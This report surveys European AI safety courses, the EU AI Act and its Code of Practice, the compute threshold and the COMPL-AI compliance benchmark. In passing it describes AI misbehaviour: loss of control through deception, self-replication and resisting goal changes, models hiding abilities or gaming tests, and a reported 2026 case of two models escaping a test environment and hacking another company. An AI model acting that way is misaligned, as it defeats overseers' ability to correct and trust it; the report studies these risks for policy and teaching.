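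The argument is strongest for courses such as ETH's, whose methods an engineer can use on any model. It is weaker for loss of control, where a company's leaders often make the important decisions. A course on the abilities of AI may also attract students to building more capable systems, with safety as an afterthought. Segerie lists Mistral, a French developer of language models, among the employers of former participants. Whether such a job is a success for the programme depends on what the person does there.

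To find out, a researcher would have to look at people's work, for example by giving former students and similar graduates the same plan for releasing a customer-service chatbot, with several faults hidden in it. The faults might include a benchmark whose questions were in the training data and an email tool that follows instructions from strangers. Markers who did not know who had taken the course would count the faults each person found. Running the test a year or two after the exam would show whether the habit of looking for faults had lasted, but not whether an employer would act on them.

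Research on ethics teaching gives some reason to think that a class can change behaviour. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 philosophy students to study either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving, then checked what they bought rather than relying on what they said. According to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, meat's share of meal-plan spending fell from 52% to 45% in the group that studied it, with no sign of a recovery over two months. Changing lunch is much easier than changing career, but the same study design would work for AI safety courses.

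### Admission by lot

Oversubscribed seminars offer an easy way to run such a study. If a department drew lots among applicants, those who got in and those who missed out would have the same interests and abilities on average. Any later difference between the groups would be due to the course or to chance. Choosing applicants by their emails, as Freiburg's organisers may have done, would fill the seminar with the keenest students and spoil the comparison.

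Saarland University's program for assigning seminar places may come closer to allowing a test of whether a course brings students into safety work. If the program breaks ties at random, the department could compare students who ranked AI Safety equally highly and differed only in whether they got a place. It is unclear whether the program breaks ties this way.

Such a study would be difficult because it would need many students. Suppose 5% of students who missed out on a place went into safety work within three years, and the course raised this to 15%. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, a study would need about 140 students in each group, which would take a dozen seminars with 12 places each. A study that measured an earlier outcome would need fewer students. If the course raised the share who wrote a thesis on AI safety from 10% to 30%, about 60 students in each group would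 be enough, which would take six seminars. University records also list theses, so the study would not depend on survey responses.

Researchers would have to compare all the students who won a place in the draw, including those who later dropped out, with all those who didn't. They would also need to ask what the students without a place did instead, since some would join a student group or take a similar seminar. The result would apply only to students who wanted to take the course, but this matters little for an elective, since only those students enrol.

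## What the EU AI Act means by safety, and whether it requires anyone to teach it

The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, does not require any university to teach AI safety. Its one general training duty, in Article 4, applies to organisations that supply or use AI, and it requires far less than a master's course. Safety courses are more likely to change careers if there are jobs afterwards, and the Act could create some by making companies test their AI for dangers.

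### A product-safety law

The Act grew out of EU rules on products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Before selling a lift, the manufacturer has to show that it meets safety requirements, and puts a CE mark on it to declare this. The Act extends this approach to AI, with duties that increase with the risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans practices at the top level, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second level covers high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and assisting in surgery, which will have to meet requirements that include accuracy and human oversight. The third level carries transparency duties, and the fourth carries none.

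Some systems are high-risk because they are "safety components" of a regulated product. The current definition, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, covers parts whose purpose is to prevent harm to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. In a lift, software that detects someone standing in the doorway is a safety component, but software that predicts which floor the lift should wait on is one only if its failure could hurt someone.

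Safety in this sense means that nobody gets injured and nothing gets damaged. The Act protects fundamental rights separately, so software that unfairly rejects job applicants is high-risk even though it injures nobody. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in summer 2026, lists the dangers that the high-risk rules address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by third parties and a lack of transparency. The seminars in Aachen and Leiden cover much the same dangers, while the Turing Seminar in Paris mostly covers other topics.

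Universities are subject to the Act's high-risk rules when they use AI to mark exams or select applicants. Their duties under these rules concern the software and don't affect what they teach.

### The compute threshold

A law about products is hard to apply to a language model, because the model has no single purpose to check it against. The Act therefore has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which gives all their providers documentation and copyright duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk.

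To decide which models carry systemic risk, the Act uses the amount of computation that went into training. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model belongs in the group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, meaning single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The usual estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

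Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are words or parts of words. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

- A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The law presumes that it carries systemic risk.
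- A model with 70 billion parameters and the same training data takes 6.3 × 10^24. This is below the threshold, so there is no presumption.

The developer of the second model could cross the threshold without making it any larger, by training it on about 24 trillion tokens.

A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Computation is also a crude measure because it reflects the work that went into a model, not what the model can do. The experts who led the drafting of the safety rules for these models assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them, but warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years. The Commission can change the figure, but it was still 10^25 in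 the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Those experts wrote the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, hosts a copy of the full text as *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies that sign must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

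The Code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the possible causes. A student from the Turing Seminar would recognise nearly all of this. The Act also raises the idea, though less prominently, in *Recital 110* of its explanatory preamble, which mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". California's Senate Bill 53 also addresses loss of control, according to Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research.

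A company that has signed the Code first works out how its model could cause each kind of harm, then tests the model and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The testers must try to stop the model from hiding its abilities, and the Code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

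CeSIA considers this too weak. Its July 2026 newsletter, *Attachez vos ceintures*, points out that nobody can sell a pressure cooker in Europe without third-party certification, while AI developers assess themselves against limits they set. This is a fair description of the law, because the requirement for outside evaluators has exceptions and is in a code that no company has to sign.

### Alignment failures inside and outside the Act

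The Act does not require AI systems to be aligned. It regulates harms, so a failure of alignment matters only if it could lead to a harm the Act covers.

Deceptive alignment in a very capable model is a clear case of loss of control. A mistake like the CoinRun agent's could fall under the high-risk rules instead. If a surgical robot learned to cut where tumours had usually been in its training images, the Act would treat this as poor accuracy or robustness in a medical product, and nobody would need to determine what goal the robot had learned.

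The Code mostly doesn't cover flattery. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful people. It also mentions public mental health, so a leading chatbot that fed the delusions of many users might be covered, but one that praises a student's faulty proof probably breaks no rule. Emergent misalignment in small models is another gap. If narrow training on insecure code made a small model give vicious advice, its developer would usually have no duty to test it for loss of control, because the model would be far below the compute threshold.

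Whatever the type of failure, the Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, or research and testing before a release. The Code partly fills the second gap, because signatories agree to assess risks during development as well. A model can do damage before anyone sells it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

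The Act's idea of safety is wider than alignment in one respect, because the Code also covers misuse, such as a terrorist using a model to design a pathogen.

### The literacy duty

Article 4 binds "providers", who develop AI systems and put them on the market or into use under their own name, and "deployers", who use them in their work. These include public authorities and even a small firm that uses a chatbot to write letters. The article has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper. Its original wording, which *EU AI Act* reproduces, required these organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf.

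The amending law changed this on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stated reason is that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and was a burden on smaller companies. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent information site, exaggerates the difference when it describes this as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort, because the earlier phrase "to their best extent" already described an effort. But the amendment did remove the words "sufficient level", which were the only standard, though a vague one, for judging the training.

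*EU AI Act* (2026), from the German teaching platform KI-Campus, welcomes that the duty survived at all. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a White & Case note for businesses, recommends keeping records of the measures taken.

A hospital could presumably comply by teaching its nurses to check letters drafted by a chatbot, without teaching them what a reward model is. A university that uses AI has the same duty towards its staff, but its students do not normally operate AI on its behalf, so Article 4 does not oblige it to teach them anything. The new version also requires the Commission and member states to support organisations' efforts. The amending law suggests two frameworks they could draw on, one on digital skills for citizens and the other on AI literacy in primary and secondary schools, neither of which is about master's degrees.

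### What applies in December 2026

The same amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules and added new bans.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendments | In force on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | Yes |
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but weaker since 27 July 2026 | Yes |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Yes |
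| Bans on AI for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and exams | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | No |

The rules on general-purpose models carried no penalties for their first year. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

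CeSIA opposed the delays when the Commission proposed them in November 2025. The Commission argued that companies could not easily comply without technical standards, which were late. CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* replied that AI providers had made this argument first, and that Article 41 already allowed the Commission to write temporary "common specifications" to fill the gap. CeSIA feared that the delay would encourage further requests to loosen the rules. It also objected to a plan to let providers declare that their own systems were not high-risk without recording this in a public EU database.

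Lawmakers kept the database entry in a shorter form, so CeSIA got part of what it wanted. They sided with the Commission on the delays, arguing that standards, common specifications and national authorities were all late and that keeping the old date would have raised costs too much. This hardly answers the point about Article 41, since the Commission could have written the specifications itself. The Commission could be right that companies were not ready and still share the blame for it.

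The delay matters less for CeSIA's subject than its criticism suggests. The postponed rules concern uses such as hiring and products such as medical devices, although CeSIA described the proposal as a loosening of the rules on generative AI. The dates for the duties on systemic risk, including loss of control, did not change.

### Does the law create demand for courses?

Advocates of more safety courses could argue that the Act makes them necessary because its duties require people who understand AI safety, there are too few such people, and universities can train more.

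The Act does impose duties, but most of them require little or no knowledge of alignment. For many employees, literacy training takes a few hours, whereas even the small Turing Seminar takes more than 60. The duties on systemic risk do require expertise, but only at a handful of companies. The Code's drafters gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples, all of which are American.

The Act also cannot explain how the subject got into universities, because the courses in Zurich, Aachen, Paris and Tartu all began before it entered into force in August 2024. Some of their founders could have anticipated the law, which the Commission proposed in 2021, but that first draft had no chapter on general-purpose models. The organisers in Paris wanted recruits and academic respect for the field, and they would have had the same reasons without the Act.

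A better version of the argument is that somebody has to enforce the rules, test the models and write the standards. There is good evidence of hiring at the AI Office. Its first recruitment round, in March 2024, sought technology specialists, and ERA Portal Austria (2024) listed model evaluation and model alignment among the relevant experience. According to a reply to the European Parliament reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the office later had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan put the unit at 36 people in late July.

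The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) announced about 40 more contract jobs in enforcement during 2027, if the budget allows. The two units concerned currently have 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, so this would be a large expansion. But one of the two units deals with regulation and compliance, and the European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026) is a vacancy notice for a lawyer in that unit.

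Forty jobs, some of them for lawyers, are not many for the whole EU. The evaluation programme in Valencia alone rejected many times that number of applicants. Even if the AI Office filled every post with someone from a safety course, a few good programmes could train enough people.

A lack of courses is also probably not what holds the office back. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it had recruited 27 technology specialists in its first two rounds. The Code's drafters wanted the safety unit to grow to 100 people and blamed the Commission's hiring rules for the difficulty in recruiting. They recommended copying the UK's AI Security Institute, which approaches candidates directly, hires quickly and pays technical staff much more than is usual in government. More university courses would not raise the office's salaries. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*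 (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that critics still thought enforcement was too slow and short of resources.

For testers outside the AI Office, suitable qualifications under the Code include a doctorate or equivalent research experience, a published and widely used test method, or three years' work in the field. For a new field, equivalent experience from studying it can replace the three years. This is the closest the rules come to recognising a university course, but three years of full-time study are worth 180 credits. The Turing Seminar's 2.5 credits are a little over 1% of that, and the Bonn course's nine are 5%. An elective can lead a student towards a doctorate or a first job in testing, but does not qualify anyone by itself.

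Standards bodies and the organisations that will certify high-risk products may need more people than the AI Office does, but there are no known hiring figures for them. The standards may be late because experts are scarce, or only because committees are slow. Graduates of courses on robustness, such as ETH's, would fit best in standards and certification work, though the new deadlines have probably delayed some of the demand by a year or more.

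The Act may help courses indirectly. A professor who proposes a seminar on loss of control can now show sceptical colleagues that an official EU code lists it as one of four risks. There is no evidence yet that a department has approved a course for that reason.

### Switzerland

The Act applies to some Swiss organisations, although it is not Swiss law. Article 2 covers companies anywhere that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market. It also covers organisations outside the EU if people use their AI systems' output in the EU. A Zurich company that sells AI recruitment software to a firm in Munich is therefore subject to the Act, including the literacy duty, but a Zurich hospital that uses AI only for patients in Zurich is not.

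The Act gives ETH Zurich and EPFL even less reason to teach anything than it gives universities in the EU, and it exempts models they develop solely for scientific research. Their graduates may still work under it, since any Swiss company that wants European customers will need people who can test AI systems. The AI Office is a less likely employer because EU institutions normally hire citizens of member states. A Swiss graduate of ETH would therefore find it harder than a German classmate to get one of the 40 posts.

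## How courses teach the AI Act

ETH Zurich spent part of one lecture for engineering students on AI regulation almost four months before the European Parliament voted for the AI Act, even though the Act is not Swiss law. Law schools in Namur and Zurich teach whole courses on the legal questions AI raises. Other programmes teach some AI law to working engineers, doctoral students or anyone who can attend for a few evenings.

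### A small topic at ETH

ETH Zurich's course Reliable and Trustworthy AI covered "AI Regulations and checking model compliance" in part of a lecture on 22 November 2023. The lecture belonged to the privacy part of the course and also covered synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones. The 2024 course again gave the topic part of one lecture.

In 2025 ETH Zurich dropped that lecture and moved the Act to the new part on generative AI, under the heading of linking regulation to technical evaluation. Students had a lecture on benchmarking on 3 December and a guest lecture from the company LatticeFlow, "Beyond AI Governance", a week later. The Act got no more time than before, and possibly less, but it was now taught alongside the lecture on how to test a model. By then the professor behind the course, Martin Vechev, and his colleagues had published a method for testing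 language models against the Act.

### From an article to a score

Researchers at ETH, LatticeFlow and INSAIT, an AI institute in Sofia, released the method, called COMPL-AI, in October 2024 as a free set of tests. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov et al., 2024) describes the problem they started from, which is that the Act's wording is too vague for engineers to apply. For instance, the Act requires "appropriate" explainability without specifying how much is appropriate or how to measure it.

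They went through the whole Act and collected the requirements for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They translated these into properties that researchers already study, sorted the properties under the Act's six ethical principles, and looked for existing benchmarks to measure each one. One requirement shows how this works:

1. The principle is transparency, which includes telling people when they are dealing with an AI system.
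2. Article 50(1) turns this into a duty. Providers must design systems that interact with people so that those people are informed.
3. The researchers' technical version is that a language model must not claim to be human.
4. Their benchmark is a list of 74 yes-or-no questions, which they generated with ChatGPT. Some are direct, and others are misleading, such as a request that the model verify its "human status".
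5. The score is the share of questions on which the model denies being human.

Three of the 12 models tested, including Claude 3 Opus, scored 1.00. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.59. Yi-34B, a Chinese open model, scored 0.36, answering about 27 of the 74 questions correctly.

The researchers then averaged the scores. GPT-4 Turbo got 0.97 for disclosure, 0.89 for general capabilities, 0.98 for how well its confidence matched its accuracy, and zero for watermarking, because it had no watermark to test. The average of those four numbers, 0.71, is its transparency score. Averaging that with its scores on four other principles gives 0.84 overall, the highest of the 12 models, whose lowest score was 0.72.

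The overall scores are close together, but the results on single requirements vary much more.

| What the benchmarks tested | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attacks such as prompt injection | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Robustness and consistency | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Fair treatment of different groups | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Not claiming to be human | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Avoiding toxic and harmful text | 0.96 | 0.99 |
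| Not revealing memorised personal data | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Watermarking | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These models are long out of date, so the table is now more useful for teaching students about testing than for comparing products. The perfect scores for personal data are the best example. Guldimann and colleagues had no access to the models' training data, so they guessed which personal details it might contain and checked for those. They found none in any model, and they rightly attribute this to the weakness of the test.

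### What a score does not prove

A score of 1.00 for disclosure does not show that a company complies with Article 50(1), because the duty concerns the whole system and the benchmark tests only the model. A shop using Yi-34B would probably comply if it put a clear notice above the chat window saying that customers are talking to a machine. Another shop could use a model with a perfect score and still probably breach the duty by instructing it to pose as a human customer service agent.

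There is also no pass mark, and nothing in the Act determines whether GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.97, or about two wrong answers out of 74, is acceptable. Even a model that answered all 74 questions correctly could have a true failure rate of up to 4%, assuming the questions resemble what real users ask.

Guldimann and colleagues warn that their results have no legal force, and that nobody can use the scores to judge compliance until official standards exist. Even then, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains, companies may ignore the standards and rely on their own reading of the law. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) expect the requirements to become clearer as people gain experience of checking real high-risk systems.

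Averages can also hide a fault that bears directly on a legal duty. If Yi-34B had never claimed to be human, its overall score would have risen only from 0.75 to 0.78, a difference that a customer comparing overall scores would hardly notice.

Oddly, a model can become more "transparent" by getting better at programming, because the capability score, which counts towards transparency, includes a coding test. But the Act requires providers to document what their models can do, and a weak model with honest documentation meets that requirement as well as a strong one. The researchers measured capability itself, which is easy to measure but is not what the Act requires.

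A second version may fix some of this. The code page for *COMPL-AI*, a project by ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, describes a rebuilt set of tests that was still in progress. The current list has no tests for watermarks or memorised personal data, but it adds a category called "societal alignment", which includes a test of whether a model will say something it otherwise treats as false when a prompt puts it under pressure. The developers also plan to cover the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which names loss of control. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, even on the same benchmark.

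### The company's interest

In INSAIT's launch announcement (2024), a European Commission spokesperson welcomed COMPL-AI as a "first step" in translating the Act into technical requirements. The announcement presents the project as the work of three organisations, but they are closely connected. Vechev is a professor at ETH, the founder and scientific director of INSAIT, and a co-founder of LatticeFlow AI. Andreas Krause, another ETH professor, also co-founded LatticeFlow AI.

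LatticeFlow sells assessments of AI systems and uses COMPL-AI in its marketing. According to Greater Zurich Area, the Swiss innovation agency gave the company about $3 million towards a platform that combines governance with technical tests. In early 2025 LatticeFlow issued a press release about smaller models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, titled "LatticeFlow AI's COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models". That title makes a much stronger claim than the COMPL-AI paper, whose disclaimer rules out treating the results as legal findings.

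None of this makes the tests wrong, and the code and paper are public, so anyone can see that the transparency score includes a coding test. But the company benefits when customers believe that a benchmark can show compliance, and a good lecture on the subject would question that belief. If CeSIA's students in Paris should know who pays their teacher, ETH's students should know that their professor co-founded the guest speaker's company, though ETH may well tell them.

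### Courses that begin with the law

The University of Namur in Belgium teaches the Act through role play. The two-credit course is compulsory for students on an advanced master's in digital law and has five three-hour modules, each built around a scenario. Each group plays one of the parties involved, such as management, employees or customers, then presents its analysis and answers questions. Students may use AI tools in class.

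Two of the five planned modules are about the Act, one on how to apply it and the other on the documents it requires. The documentation is difficult when the necessary information is spread across several companies. For example, a bank might hire a software firm to build a tool for assessing loan applications on top of another company's language model. The model's developer knows how it trained the model, the software firm knows how the parts fit together, and only the bank knows its customers. None of them can write all the documentation alone, so the students have to work out what each company must provide to the others and put it in the contracts.

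There is no exam. Each group normally gets a single grade for its work in class, though the lecturers can adjust it for students who stand out. A student in a strong group could therefore get a good grade without understanding the Act.

At the University of Zurich, the law professor Florent Thouvenin and the computer scientist Abraham Bernstein taught "Artificial Intelligence: Technology and Law" together in spring 2026. Students worked in groups of three or four, which had to include both lawyers and computer scientists. Each group pitched an idea in March and by 15 May handed in either a paper of up to 10,000 words or something they had built, such as an app, with a shorter text. At a workshop a week later, each group presented for 20 minutes, another group criticised the work for ten, and everyone discussed it for half an hour.

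The course compares the EU's AI-specific law with the Swiss government's plan to adapt existing laws. It also compares how computer scientists and lawyers try to prevent bad outcomes. Computer scientists will often try to build a system that cannot do the forbidden thing, while lawyers may accept that the system could do it and make sure that someone is liable if it does. The difference is important for loss of control, because liability is of little use if nobody is left who can enforce it.

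Courses on the Act also go out of date quickly. In May 2026, a student could have learned that the high-risk rules would start in August, but the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a delay had taken effect by the end of July. Namur's emphasis on method should stay useful for longer than a list of dates.

### Professional and general programmes

Six German AI research centres planned an online certificate course for doctoral students in November 2026, lasting four full days. According to BIFOLD's *2026 Certificate Course Responsible AI*, researchers from different disciplines would teach in pairs, aiming to develop judgement rather than cover everything. The day on governance would include an hour on putting the AI Act into practice. An hour on the first day would cover the Act's requirements on bias, then ways of finding bias in a language model's training data. These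 are the only sessions whose titles mention the Act, and they take up two of about 22 hours, including breaks. No title mentions alignment or loss of control, though one session was planned on the privacy and security of AI agents.

CentraleSupélec's executive school and the research institute IRT SystemX have designed a longer programme for engineers. IRT SystemX's *Trusted AI Advanced Master's Degree* lists legal and ethical challenges, standards, robustness, bias detection, and how designers should work with the people who certify their systems. Students finish with a thesis based on a job. The date of the next session is "to be determined", so the programme may not be running now.

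A central idea in that degree is the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. For a delivery robot, the conditions might be dry pavements, daylight and a speed below six kilometres an hour. The engineers test the robot within those limits and make sure it stops outside them. This is a sound way to make a robot safe, and it suits the Act's rules on products. It helps much less with a chatbot, because users may ask about subjects as different as tax and chest pain.

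Teams at ENS Paris-Saclay developed BrevetAI for people with no technical background. Université Paris-Saclay's *BrevetAI.fr* (2026) describes a 10-hour track and a 20-hour track, covering how AI works and its ethical, environmental and legal implications. Both include an assessment and can earn students ECTS credits, although even the longer track is less than one credit's worth of work. The university's students and staff have had access since September 2025. A year later, the university opened the programme to the public, free except for an optional certificate, and began offering subscriptions to companies and other universities.

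An employer could reasonably use BrevetAI to meet its AI literacy duty. ENS Paris-Saclay, which produced BrevetAI, also hosts the Turing Seminar, a safety elective for a few dozen mathematicians. BrevetAI is meant for everybody and could reach far more people, but nothing in its description suggests that it covers models with unintended goals.

### Does compliance narrow safety?

Students can also study what a law should achieve, a question that a compliance course can easily skip. Matthieu Carreau had to consider it in "AI Act: what rules for foundation models?", one of the projects EffiSciences listed from the Turing Seminar's hackathon in November 2023. Negotiators were still arguing about what the Act should require of such models, so there were no rules to comply with yet. Another student, Mathis Embit, had to consider the same question to compare the main ways of regulating AI.

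Someone worried about such courses could argue as follows:

1. A course has a limited number of hours, so time spent on the Act is time taken from something else.
2. Compliance is about what a company can document today.
3. Alignment is largely about failures that no standard yet measures.
4. So the more a course treats safety as compliance, the less its students will learn about alignment.

The ETH course spent very little time on regulation, and after ETH removed the regulation lecture in 2025, the course still had no lecture on alignment. Teaching the law is therefore not what keeps alignment out of the course.

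COMPL-AI supports the second premise. Guldimann and colleagues set no technical requirement for human oversight, the Act's first principle, because they regarded it as a matter for the whole system and the people around it. They had no reliable way to measure explainability and found no agreed definition or benchmark for corrigibility. In the Act, corrigibility concerns whether people can easily correct or reverse a system's results, whereas alignment researchers use the word for a system that lets people correct it or shut it down. The gaps are in the areas closest to loss of control. But COMPL-AI points them out and calls for more work on them, so students who read it will learn what is missing. The code of practice also requires its signatories to assess loss of control, although nobody has a dependable test for it, so compliance sometimes goes beyond what is easy to document.

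The third premise is weaker now than it was in 2024, because there are benchmarks for flattery and for honesty under pressure, and COMPL-AI includes one for honesty under pressure. These benchmarks are still not standards, because nobody has said what score is good enough. The premise also holds for the most worrying failure, in which a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, since a good score could then be misleading.

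The conclusion describes a real danger, but few of the safety courses treat safety as compliance. The only legal topic in Tübingen's course description is copyright. Hahn's seminar in Saarbrücken and Mai's course in Bonn focus on aligning models. The Namur course does teach compliance, but to future lawyers, who would probably not have taken an alignment course instead. The argument fits the Trusted AI degree best, because its graduates should know how to get a braking system certified but could finish without hearing that a model might hide its abilities.

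Defenders of teaching the Act reply that it gives engineers a reason to care about safety and a concrete test to work with. The first claim is plausible, since the threat of a large fine gets a manager's attention, but there is no good evidence that the Act motivates students. ETH taught robustness for six years before adding regulation to the programme. Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in Higher Education*, note that the field lacks solid evidence on which ways of teaching AI ethics work.

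The second half is better because a class can run, read and argue over its seventy-four questions about being human in an afternoon. But students may learn to raise the score and forget its purpose, which alignment courses call specification gaming when a machine does it. The transparency score, for example, includes a coding test, so a developer could easily raise it by training the model to write better programs, without making users any better informed.

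Weuts and colleagues, from Leuven, Hohenheim, Bonn and elsewhere, have drawn up a semester plan that combines alignment with the AI Act. They say that engineering students learn to build systems, law students learn the rules, and the two groups hardly meet. Their plan covers five kinds of failure: flawed data, goals that differ from what people wanted, poor generalisation, misuse, and weak oversight, including systems that exploit the way people monitor them. The course would introduce law students to the alignment problem and engineering students to the Act. The plan is a proposal, and no university is known to have taught it in full.

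A lecturer with a single session could still do something similar with Article 50(1) and the 74 questions. Students would design one system that gets a perfect score on the questions but breaks the law, and another that fails them but complies.
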